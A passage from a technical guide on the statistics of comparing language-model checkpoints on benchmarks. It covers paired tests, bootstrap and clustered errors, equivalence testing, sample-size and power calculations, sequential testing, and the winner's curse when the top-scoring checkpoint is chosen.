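On larger benchmarks, the test can detect small differences. In Kübler and colleagues' experiment, 8-bit storage lowered Llama 3.1's score by 0.79 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.000017. They calculate that in a typical comparison of this kind, where scores are near 50 percent and only one model answers correctly on one question in ten, ignoring the pairing would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

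They also write that they can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real degradation, but the evidence for that is weaker. It comes from a 70-billion-weight model that lost 0.29 points. They count a drop as significant if any of three one-sided tests, which combine the benchmarks in different ways, gives a p-value below 0.05. Here the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. Running three tests makes a false alarm more likely than running one, and a two-sided version of the first test would have a p-value right at 0.05.

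Because agreements don't affect McNemar's test, developers can save computing time by leaving out questions on which the candidates will almost certainly agree. Kübler and colleagues had Llama 3.1 answer each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, ten times with some randomness. On 5,604 questions, the result was the same every time. Leaving these out would have nearly halved the work while keeping 1,662 of the 1,864 questions on which the original model and the 8-bit version disagreed. But the remaining questions don't give a fair estimate of either model's score on the full benchmark.

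### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with other questions by drawing repeatedly from the questions already available. For A and B, it works like this:

1. Make a list of the 1,000 questions with both checkpoints' results beside each one.
2. Draw 1,000 questions from the list at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
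3. Calculate A's score minus B's score on this new set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.

The standard deviation of the resulting differences estimates the standard error, and the middle 95 percent of them form a confidence interval. For A and B, the standard error is again about 0.96 points and the interval is about −0.7 to 3.1. B scores higher than A in roughly 10 percent of the resamples.

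When the developers draw sets of questions, they must keep both checkpoints' results on each question together. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) draws 1,000 sets and uses each one for every method it compares. If the developers drew separate sets for A and B, they would get the unpaired standard error of 2.0 points.

Wang shows the effect on the two training runs compared on SWE-bench Verified in the last section. With an unpaired bootstrap, the ranking of the two runs often reversed. With a paired bootstrap, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 by reducing the answer-sampling noise. The 3.5 figure is evidence about the two runs and doesn't identify the best checkpoint.

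For an average over many unrelated questions, the bootstrap adds little. Wang proves that it gives nearly the same answer as the paired standard error and McNemar's test, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. The bootstrap is useful when the score isn't a simple average, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. McNemar's test is preferable for right-or-wrong results, especially when few questions are discordant, but it gives only a p-value, so developers should also report the paired difference and its interval.

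A permutation test is another option when answers receive partial credit. It repeatedly swaps the two checkpoints' scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often this produces a gap at least as large as the observed one. Kübler and colleagues found that it gives almost exactly the same p-values as McNemar's test for right-or-wrong results. They also found that it worked better on graded scores than converting each score to pass or fail.

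Resampling questions isn't enough to show that one training method is better than another, because that claim also has to hold for new training runs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) applied a cautious paired bootstrap procedure to gains of 1 to 2 points from new methods. With only three training seeds, small gains did not pass the procedure, even where unpaired tests gave low p-values. A developer choosing between checkpoints A and B doesn't need to show that the difference would hold for new training runs.

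### Questions that come in groups

All these calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. But many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or several bugs from one software repository. If A handles a passage with five questions better than B, it may win all five, and those wins are not five separate pieces of evidence.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which treats each group as a unit. For each group, add up the amounts by which *dᵢ* differs from its overall average, and square the total. Then add the squares for all the groups, take the square root and divide by the number of questions:

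clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √(Σ over groups of [Σ in the group of (*dᵢ* − average difference)]²).

If the questions in a group are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If their deviations tend to have the same sign, the group's total is large, and squaring that total makes the result larger than the ordinary standard error.

Miller compared the two kinds of standard error for single scores of Anthropic models:

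| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics, translated) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading exams) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Clustering may have a smaller effect on a paired difference, because a hard passage lowers both checkpoints' scores and that shared part cancels. One checkpoint can still tend to do better than the other throughout a group, so the developers need to calculate the clustered standard error from the differences themselves.

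Suppose the questions given to A and B come from 200 passages, with five questions each. If questions are in equal groups of *m* and the differences within a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the mean difference grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 1.4, which raises the standard error from 0.96 to 1.13 points and widens the interval to between −1.0 and 3.4.

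The ordinary McNemar test doesn't work when several questions share a passage, because their results aren't independent. A bootstrap works if it resamples whole passages instead of single questions. Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent either, so developers should average their scores before calculating the standard error. Treating ten answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results would make the score look far more precise than it is.

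### Small benchmarks

The interval of −0.7 to 3.1 points relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages over enough unrelated questions approximately follow a bell-shaped (normal) curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how such intervals perform with few questions, starting with the score of one model. They picked 100 true scores at random between 0 and 100 percent. For each score, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Since they knew the true scores, they could count how often an interval contained the right one.

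With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval missed the true score 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5. It did worse with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals also missed too often. If a model gets 30 out of 30 right, for example, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100 percent. The Wilson interval, an older formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single scores, runs from 88.6 to 100 percent.

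Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value is before the data arrive, and updates it using the results. They start by treating all true scores as equally plausible. After *S* right answers out of *N*, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution.

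To compare two models on the same questions, the paper's method first draws 10,000 combinations of a true score for each model and a correlation between their results, from a prior that gives more weight to positive correlations. It then weights each combination by how well it predicts the four counts in a table like the one for A and B, and draws again from these combinations according to those weights. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the differences between the two true scores in the second draw. In the paper's simulations, this interval contained the true difference about as often as intended, while the normal and bootstrap intervals contained it much less often than intended on small benchmarks.

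The main simulations gave the Bayesian method some advantage, because the true scores came from the same distribution that it used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the scores from other distributions, some Bayesian intervals were too wide, but they generally contained the true value at least as often as the normal intervals did.

Their most relevant result for near ties is in an appendix. When two models had the same true score, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals contained the true difference about equally often. Part of the reason may be that the normal interval can contain the true difference by accident even when the method fails. If two checkpoints agree on all 30 questions, the paired formula gives an interval from exactly 0 to 0. This contains the true difference if there is none, but the same 30 agreements would give the same interval even if one checkpoint were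 really 5 points better.

The number of discordant questions is a better guide than the size of the benchmark to whether the normal approximation is safe for a difference. If only six of a thousand questions are discordant, they provide little evidence about which checkpoint is more often right on such questions. A and B have 92 discordant questions, and all the methods in this section give nearly the same answer for them.

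### Two misreadings of the p-value

The p-value of 0.21 does not mean there is a 21 percent chance that A and B are equally good, because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, as did the earlier test of A against its 69 percent target. Two checkpoints with different weights are unlikely to have exactly the same true score anyway. The p-value also does not mean there is a 79 percent chance that A is better.

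Estimating the probability that A is better requires a prior. If every possible share of the discordant questions is equally plausible beforehand, A's 52 wins out of 92 make it about 89 percent probable that A is better. But neighbouring checkpoints rarely differ much. If earlier runs suggest that their true differences are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of half a point, the probability falls to about 72 percent, which still makes A the better guess.

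A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that the checkpoints are equal. The observed difference of 1.2 points is as far from 2.4 as it is from zero, so testing against a true difference of 2.4 points would give the same p-value of 0.21. The result is therefore no better evidence that the checkpoints are equal than that A is 2.4 points better.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found these mistakes widespread even among people with advanced training in statistics.

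### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

An equivalence test can show that two checkpoints' true scores are close enough, though no finite test can show that they are exactly equal. The developers first set a practical margin, the largest difference in true score that they wouldn't care about. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual method, called two one-sided tests. One test is of the hypothesis that A is better by at least the margin, and the other is of the hypothesis that B is. If the developers can reject both hypotheses, the checkpoints are equivalent for practical purposes.

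Suppose the developers set an equivalence margin of 1 point before the evaluation, and A then scores 1.2 points higher than B. If B were actually 1 point better, that result would be 2.2 points, or 2.3 standard errors, from the true difference. The p-value is 0.011, so the developers can reject the hypothesis that B is better by a point or more. They can't reject the hypothesis that A is better by a point or more (p = 0.58), because its observed lead is already above 1 point. They therefore can't conclude that the two checkpoints are equivalent within the margin.

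A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90 percent because each test has a 5 percent error rate at one end of the interval. For A and B, the interval is 1.2 ± 1.645 × 0.96, or −0.4 to 2.8 points, which extends well beyond +1.

A developer who already prefers A may need only the first of the two tests. It supports the claim that A's true score isn't lower than B's by a point or more. It doesn't support the claim that the two are equivalent, which someone might want to make to justify keeping B because it is cheaper to run.

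The developers should set the margin according to how much harm a wrong choice would do. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin in advance. Otherwise the developers of A and B could notice that a 3-point margin would contain the interval and only then decide that a 3-point difference doesn't matter.

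A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can together give four outcomes. Three of the comparisons by Kübler and colleagues, plus the running example, cover all four, using a 1-point margin. The three rows for Llama models show how much the score dropped after a switch to a less precise number format.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | 90 percent interval | Difference detected? | Within 1 point? |
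|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.8 | No | Not shown |
| Llama 8B, FP8 format | −0.04 | −0.35 to 0.27 | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit integers | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit stored calculations | 0.79 | 0.48 to 1.10 | Yes | Not shown |

A report that gave only the test result would list both of the first two rows as "no significant difference". But the FP8 version is close enough to the original for anyone who accepts a 1-point margin, while the comparison between A and B remains unresolved. In the third row, the loss is real but smaller than the margin.

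With 1,000 questions and 92 disagreements, A and B could not have passed the equivalence test with a 1-point margin even if their scores had been identical, because the 90 percent interval for the difference would have run from -1.6 to +1.6 points.

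## How many questions and repeated answers does a small difference need?

The 1,000 questions that A and B answered were too few to show either that A is better or that the two are equivalent within a point. The developers could have found this out before the evaluation by calculating the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power and count a p-value below 0.05 as a detection.

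### The sample-size formula

When the true difference between two checkpoints is small, the variance of their paired difference is very close to *d*, the share of discordant questions. The standard error with *n* questions is therefore about √(*d*/*n*). Suppose A's true score is higher than B's by *δ*.

1. To give a p-value below 0.05, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
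2. The observed difference varies from one set of questions to another along a bell curve centred on *δ*. It lands no more than 0.84 standard errors below the centre, or anywhere above it, 80 percent of the time.
3. The power is therefore 80 percent when *δ* is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

Replacing the standard error with √(*d*/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d*/*δ*² ≈ 7.84 × *d*/*δ*².

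A and B disagreed on 9.2 percent of questions, so detecting a true difference of 1 point would take about 7,200 questions. If each checkpoint answered its own set, the sum of the two variances, 0.415, would replace *d*, and each set would need about 33,000 questions. The table also includes a discordance rate of 20.5 percent, which Wang's rule of thumb implies for two models with scores like these.

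| True difference (points) | 9.2% discordant | 20.5% discordant | Separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29,000 | 64,000 | 130,000 |
| 1 | 7,200 | 16,000 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 290 | 640 | 1,300 |

Developers who can't get more questions can instead solve the formula for the minimum detectable difference, which is 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*), or 2.7 points for A and B. If A's true lead were exactly the 1.2 points observed, a test with 1,000 questions would detect it only 24 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 5,000 questions.

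The calculation needs an estimate of the discordance rate before the evaluation, and earlier checkpoints from the same run are a good source. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, calculate that 500 questions can detect a difference of 4.0 points at 10 percent discordance and 2.8 points at 5 percent. In their experiment, the small model OPT-2.7B lost 3.2 points on 500 questions when they stored its weights in a 4-bit format. They couldn't tell whether this loss was above the detectable minimum because they hadn't kept the results for individual questions. They advise developers to record the number of questions, the assumed discordance and the resulting minimum detectable difference before the evaluation, and to recalculate if the measured discordance could plausibly be higher than assumed.

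A smaller gain can be better evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, compares two kinds of change on the same number of questions. It treats a 3.0-point gain from the first as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from the second, because the first changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of questions.

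Standard sample-size calculators can also mislead. In an example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), two models have true scores of 65 and 60 percent, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. Comparing them on the same questions requires 1,028 questions. Three of the five formulas and programs Kotawala tried report the number needed per model in an unpaired comparison. Users who multiply that number by one minus the correlation, a common shortcut for paired data, get 515, about half the correct number.

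### What benchmarks of current sizes can detect

The next table applies the formula to some well-known benchmarks. The sizes of GSM8K, MATH and MMLU come from *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The last two columns give the minimum detectable difference in points, assuming one answer per question.

| Benchmark | Questions | 9.2% discordant | 20.5% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
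| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,317 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Actual discordance differs between benchmarks and between pairs of models, so these figures mainly show the effect of benchmark size. In the fine-tuning runs of Chang and colleagues, the best checkpoint scored an average of 0.97 points higher than the last. Only the two largest benchmarks in the table could reliably detect a true difference that small, and only between checkpoints that rarely disagree. For the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 at 9.2 percent discordance, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 9.0 points, which would require one checkpoint to win nearly every discordant task.

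*MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, publishes an average minimum detectable difference for each benchmark, based on comparisons among nine models. The values range from 0.8 to 8.7 points. This is useful because readers can see which gaps in a results table are too small for the benchmark to detect reliably.

Even a large benchmark can have too few questions to separate closely ranked models. Kotawala compared adjacent pairs among the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro. For four of the nine pairs, the formula requires more than the benchmark's 12,032 questions for a gap of the observed size. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number of such pairs to six.

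A benchmark can be too small to detect a difference reliably even when the p-value is just below 0.05. On the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049. Kotawala found that this was about half the number of questions needed for 80 percent power. A result at the threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero, but 80 percent power requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. The number of questions needed depends on the square of that ratio, and (1.96/2.8)² is 0.49. If the true difference were exactly 0.46 points, a new set of the same size would give a significant result only about half the time.

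### Repeating each answer

So far each checkpoint has answered each question once. If both answer every question *K* times and the developers average the results on each question, only the answer-sampling part of the variance shrinks:

variance of the observed difference = (question-sampling variance + answer-sampling variance/*K*)/*n*.

The results for A and B don't show how their variance of 0.092 divides between question sampling and answer sampling. The earlier illustration, in which A had an even chance on 36 percent of questions, can't apply because it would have produced about 180 discordant questions instead of 92. Suppose instead that both checkpoints have an even chance on the same 14.4 percent of questions, that one is always right and the other always wrong on another 2 percent, and that they always agree on the rest. The question-sampling variance is then 0.020 and the answer-sampling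 variance is 0.072, which add up to the observed 0.092.

| Answers per question | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 1.3 |

Four answers per question bring most of the improvement available from repetition. Repetition doesn't reduce the noise from sampling questions, so a test with these 1,000 questions can't detect a 1-point difference with 80 percent power, however many times each question is answered. Detecting that difference would take at least 1,570 questions of this kind.

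In Miller's example with 198 questions and much noisier results, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, further repeats could not lower it below about 6.6 points. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without first writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score, which removes the answer-sampling noise without any repeats.

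Averaging repeated answers helps most when the two models have similar chances of answering each question correctly. On HumanEval, Wang's threshold for a significant difference was 11 points. Pairing or averaging alone lowered it to 8, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4. These thresholds apply to the observed difference, and a true difference of the same size would be missed half the time. To be detected 80 percent of the time, a true difference must be about 1.4 times the threshold, or roughly 16 points with neither method and between 3 and 6 with both.

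The variance formula also accounts for the rise from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors when Wang averaged each of two training runs over five consecutive checkpoints. The standard error from sampling questions was a sixth of that from sampling answers, so dividing the answer-sampling variance by five should make the total standard error about 2.1 times smaller. This predicts a rise from 1.7 to about 3.6 standard errors.

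A developer choosing one of the five checkpoints needs repeated answers from each, because averaging across the checkpoints treats any differences among them as noise.

With enough repeats, even a tiny consistent difference becomes statistically significant, so developers also need to decide the smallest difference that matters in practice. They should also check that average accuracy is what they care about. Wang describes one model that has a 10 percent chance of answering each question correctly and another that always gets half of the questions right and the rest wrong. The second has a much higher average, but the first would eventually solve every question if users could check its answers and keep trying.

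### New questions or more repeats?

If every answer takes the same compute and unused questions are available, it is better to add new questions than to repeat old ones. New questions reduce both the noise from which questions were chosen and the noise from variation between answers to the same question, while repeats reduce only the second. For example, if A and B each give 4,000 answers, the standard error is 0.48 points with 4,000 questions answered once and 0.62 points with 1,000 questions answered four times.

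*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested this on agents that search a collection of web pages and then answer questions from what they find. It compared two ways of planning the searches and used about 34 million tokens on each of three designs. The standard errors are in points of F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference.

| Questions | Search attempts per question | Answers per attempt | Standard error |
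|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise. With 174 questions, going from one answer per attempt to five lowered the standard error only from 1.67 to 1.54. In a separate test on 96 questions, setting the temperature to 0 cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3 to 3.4 percent but barely changed the standard error of the comparison (2.38 against 2.36).

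The designs were harder to rank by cost. Token discounts and search fees affected them differently, and the data didn't show whether more questions or five answers per attempt gave better value.

Repeats make more sense when new questions are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each one. If adding a question costs *q* and getting one more answer from both checkpoints costs *a*, the best number of repeats is

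*K* = √((answer-sampling variance/question-sampling variance) × (*q*/*a*)).

In the example for A and B, the ratio of the variances is 3.6. If a new question costs ten times as much as a pair of answers, the best choice is √(3.6 × 10), or six answers per question. If the developers have already used every question in a fixed benchmark, they can only add repeats, which cannot reduce the noise below the level set by question sampling.

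Developers can estimate the two variances from a pilot run, but a small pilot may misjudge how much each contributes. Ning and colleagues attributed 69.5 percent of the variance in a single result to the questions when they had two search attempts at each of 48 questions, but 31.6 percent when they had five attempts at each of the same questions.

### Significant results from weak tests

A test with low power misses most real differences, and the differences it does detect are exaggerated. Suppose that A's true lead over B is half a point. With 1,000 questions and 9.2 percent discordance, a significant result requires an observed difference of at least 1.9 points, nearly four times the true lead. Only 8 percent of evaluations would produce a significant result. The observed differences in those evaluations would average about 2.3 points in size, and about one in twelve would favor B.

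If A's true lead were 1 point, the power (the chance of getting a significant result) would be 18 percent. Significant results would overstate the lead by a factor of 2.4 on average, but fewer than one in a hundred of them would favour B.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which examined statistical power in language research, calls the exaggeration Type M error (M for magnitude) and a wrong sign Type S error. Both errors grow when there are fewer questions, when the true difference is smaller and when the models agree less often. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) recounts an example by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin in which power is only 6 percent. Significant results in that example exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24 percent of them have the wrong sign.

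The same guide describes how an exaggerated result can make the next study too small. Developers who planned a follow-up to detect a 2.3-point lead would use about 1,400 questions. If the true lead were half a point, they would need 29,000. The follow-up would probably fail to detect the lead, and they might wrongly conclude that the second evaluation was flawed. It's safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision.

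### Adding questions until the p-value falls below 0.05

If developers with a p-value of 0.21 keep adding a few hundred questions and testing again until the result is significant, the error rate of an ordinary test rises above 5 percent. The 5 percent rate applies to one look at the data, and each further look is another chance to get a low p-value by luck. If A and B had equal true scores, five evenly spaced looks would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 14 percent of the time, and ten looks about 19 percent. With no limit on the number of questions, a false result would eventually be certain.

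*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally good models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Ordinary tests, corrected for the number of pairs, produced at least one false claim of a difference in 30 to 51 percent of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned check, the rate was below 4 percent.

Group sequential tests, which medical researchers have used for decades, solve this by fixing the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each. With five looks, a common version by the statistician Pocock stops early only if the p-value is below about 0.016. If the p-value never falls that low, the full evaluation uses almost a quarter more questions than an ordinary test with the same power.

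Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of models that answer questions about images. When the scores differed by more than 2 points, early stopping usually saved at least 60 percent of the work. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the test typically used the whole benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, also warns that close models may need almost all the questions. Arviv and colleagues saved much more on near ties when they also let the test stop once it had shown that the two models were within 2 points of each other.

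Another kind of sequential test allows a look after every question, with no fixed schedule. Khosravi and Huo explain it as a series of bets:

1. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets a fixed share of it, say 12 percent, that A will do better than B on the next question.
2. If only A is right, the money grows by 12 percent. If only B is right, it shrinks by 12 percent. If they agree, it stays the same.
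3. The gambler repeats this on every question, always betting 12 percent of the current amount.

If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem of the mathematician Ville. The developers can therefore check after each question and declare A better as soon as the gambler has 20 units. To be able to declare either checkpoint better, they add a second gambler who bets on B and wait until one of them has 40 units.

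After A's 52 wins and B's 40, the first gambler would have 1.12⁵² × 0.88⁴⁰ ≈ 2.2 units, which is very weak evidence. If A's true lead were 1.2 points, reaching 40 units would take about 4,700 questions on average, though an unlucky evaluation could take far more. The size of the bet affects how fast the money grows but not the error rate, as long as the developers choose it without seeing the upcoming results. Khosravi and Huo average over five bet sizes because the best one depends on the unknown difference. In their simulation with 200 looks, the method made a false claim in 1.6 percent of runs.

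*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that this kind of evidence also stays valid when the decision to continue depends on the results so far. Developers who stop at 1,000 questions and later find money for more can resume with the gambler's 2.2 units, which they couldn't do with a p-value of 0.21.

To draw conclusions about a whole benchmark from part of it, the developers must first shuffle the questions, since many benchmarks sort them by subject. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) uses this approach to compare pairs of older models on HellaSwag. For each pair, it splits the benchmark into ten groups of up to 2,627 questions and scores 161 from each group.

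Kotawala found that allowing checks at any time roughly doubled the threshold for a significant result and left one more of the nine MMLU-Pro pairs unresolved. Any test that stops early tends to stop when the leader has been lucky, so the observed difference at that point is still too large on average.

A simpler option for developers who have already looked at an ordinary p-value is to use the formula to decide how many new questions they need, run both checkpoints on all of them, and test only the new results.

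## What happens when the highest scorer is chosen from many checkpoints?

The comparisons so far assumed that the developers picked A and B before seeing any scores. More often, developers evaluate ten or thirty checkpoints from a run and keep the one with the highest score. The winner has probably had some luck with the questions, so its score is too high on average. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse.

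The name comes from auctions. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the one that most overestimates its value tends to win, and so pays too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) mentions classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), Smith and Winkler described the same problem for decisions in general in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Cawley and Talbot's 2010 paper on overfitting in model selection is an early statement of the problem in machine learning. Just as training can overfit the training data, choosing the best of many models can overfit the data used to choose it. *Decision System Engineering* notes that this effect can be as large as the differences between the algorithms being compared.

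### How large the bias is

Suppose that several checkpoints have exactly the same true score, and that each observed score misses it by a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard error *σ*. If there are two checkpoints with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, the larger error is

(*e*₁ + *e*₂)/2 + |*e*₁ − *e*₂|/2.

The first term averages zero. If the errors are independent, *e*₁ − *e*₂ has a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*. The average absolute value of a bell-curve variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the second term averages *σ*/√π, or about 0.56*σ*. The higher scorer of two equally good checkpoints therefore scores about 0.56 standard errors too high on average.

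For *K* checkpoints, the probability that every error is below *x* is the probability that one error is below *x*, raised to the power *K*. Under this distribution, the largest error averages 1.16 standard errors for five checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The average grows slowly, reaching only 2.51 for 100 checkpoints.

These figures overstate the problem for checkpoints that answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions raises all their scores together. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, each one is the sum of a shared part with variance *ρσ*² and a separate part with variance (1 − *ρ*)*σ*². The shared part averages zero and has no effect on which checkpoint comes first. Only the separate parts produce the bias, so

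average excess of the top score = *m* × *σ* × √(1 − *ρ*),

where *m* is the multiplier for the number of checkpoints (0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten).

If ten checkpoints each have a true score of 70 percent and are tested on 500 questions, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. If the errors were independent, the top score would be 3.2 points too high on average, so the developers would typically report about 73 percent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be 1.4 points too high. The next table gives the excess for other numbers of checkpoints under the same conditions.

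| Equally good checkpoints | Multiplier | Excess if independent (points) | Excess at correlation 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The results of A and B have a correlation of 0.78. If the developers tested ten equally good checkpoints whose results were this closely correlated, on the same 1,000 questions, the top score would be about 1.0 point too high. With thirty checkpoints, it would be about 1.4 points too high, which is more than A's lead over B.

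Noise pushes the lowest score down as much as it pushes the highest score up. If the correlation between their scores is 0.8, ten equally good checkpoints tested on 500 questions would show an average gap of 2.8 points between the highest and lowest scores. Swings of two or three points in a training curve on a benchmark of this size are therefore weak evidence that the checkpoints differ in quality.

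Four times as many questions would halve the bias. Repeated answers would also reduce it, because the checkpoints don't share their answer-sampling noise.

The multipliers assume bell-curve errors and equally good candidates, but the direction of the bias doesn't depend on either assumption. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the top observed score is, on average, at least as high as the best candidate's true score. The chosen checkpoint's true score can't exceed the best candidate's, and it is lower whenever the developers choose wrongly.

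### An inflated score is different from a bad choice

*Valuing Winners* separates the bias in the winner's score from regret, which is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the one chosen. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the top score is inflated but the regret is zero.

For two checkpoints, let *δ* be the true difference and *s* the standard error of the observed difference. On average, the top score is too high by 0.40 × *s* × exp(−*δ*²/(2*s*²)), and the regret is *δ* times the probability of choosing the worse checkpoint. The table uses *s* = 0.96 points, the same value as for A and B.

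| True difference (points) | Average excess of the top score | Chance of choosing the worse one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | – | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 30% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2% | 0.04 |

The highest scorer is often not the best checkpoint when the checkpoints are close in true performance, but choosing it then loses little. When they are far apart, the best checkpoint nearly always scores highest, and its score is almost unbiased. The winner's curse is therefore mainly a problem for people who publish the winner's score or use it to claim an improvement.

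Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the scores also makes an ordinary significance test produce too many false positives. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the developers compare the top scorer with the last checkpoint of the run. The top scorer will be ahead with a p-value below 0.05 in about 13 percent of evaluations, compared with 2.5 percent for a checkpoint picked beforehand. If they compare the top scorer with the lowest scorer, they will get a p-value below 0.05 about 63 percent of the time.

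The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing 0.05 by the number of comparisons the developers could have made. When they compare the best of ten checkpoints with the last, there are nine possible comparisons, so the threshold is 0.0056. If they had instead noticed the pair A and B among thirty checkpoints, there would be 435 possible pairs and the threshold would be about 0.0001. The correction is strict for checkpoints that resemble each other, but it keeps the rate of false claims below 5 percent. The winner's score is still inflated, and that needs a different remedy.

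### How much of the gain survives on new questions

The formulas show how large the bias would be if the candidates were equally good. Chang and colleagues used real fine-tuning runs to measure how much of a chosen checkpoint's lead was luck. Their main collection contains 75 runs and 1,038 checkpoints, from models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. It covers 24 configurations (combinations of model, task and training settings), most with three runs using different seeds. The test questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and eight sets of commonsense questions.

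For each run, they randomly split the test questions into two halves, found the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

On the half of the questions used for the choice, the chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the last checkpoint (95 percent interval 0.92 to 1.80). On the other half, it scored 0.05 points higher (−0.22 to 0.34). The two gains differed by 1.29 points (1.01 to 1.59), so almost all of the apparent improvement came from luck with the questions used for the choice.

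The loss is close to what the winner's curse would produce. For 11 checkpoints that all have a true score of 70 percent, with a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives an excess of 1.3 points on half of GSM8K (about 660 questions). The accuracy and correlation are assumptions, and the real runs varied, so the close match is partly a coincidence.

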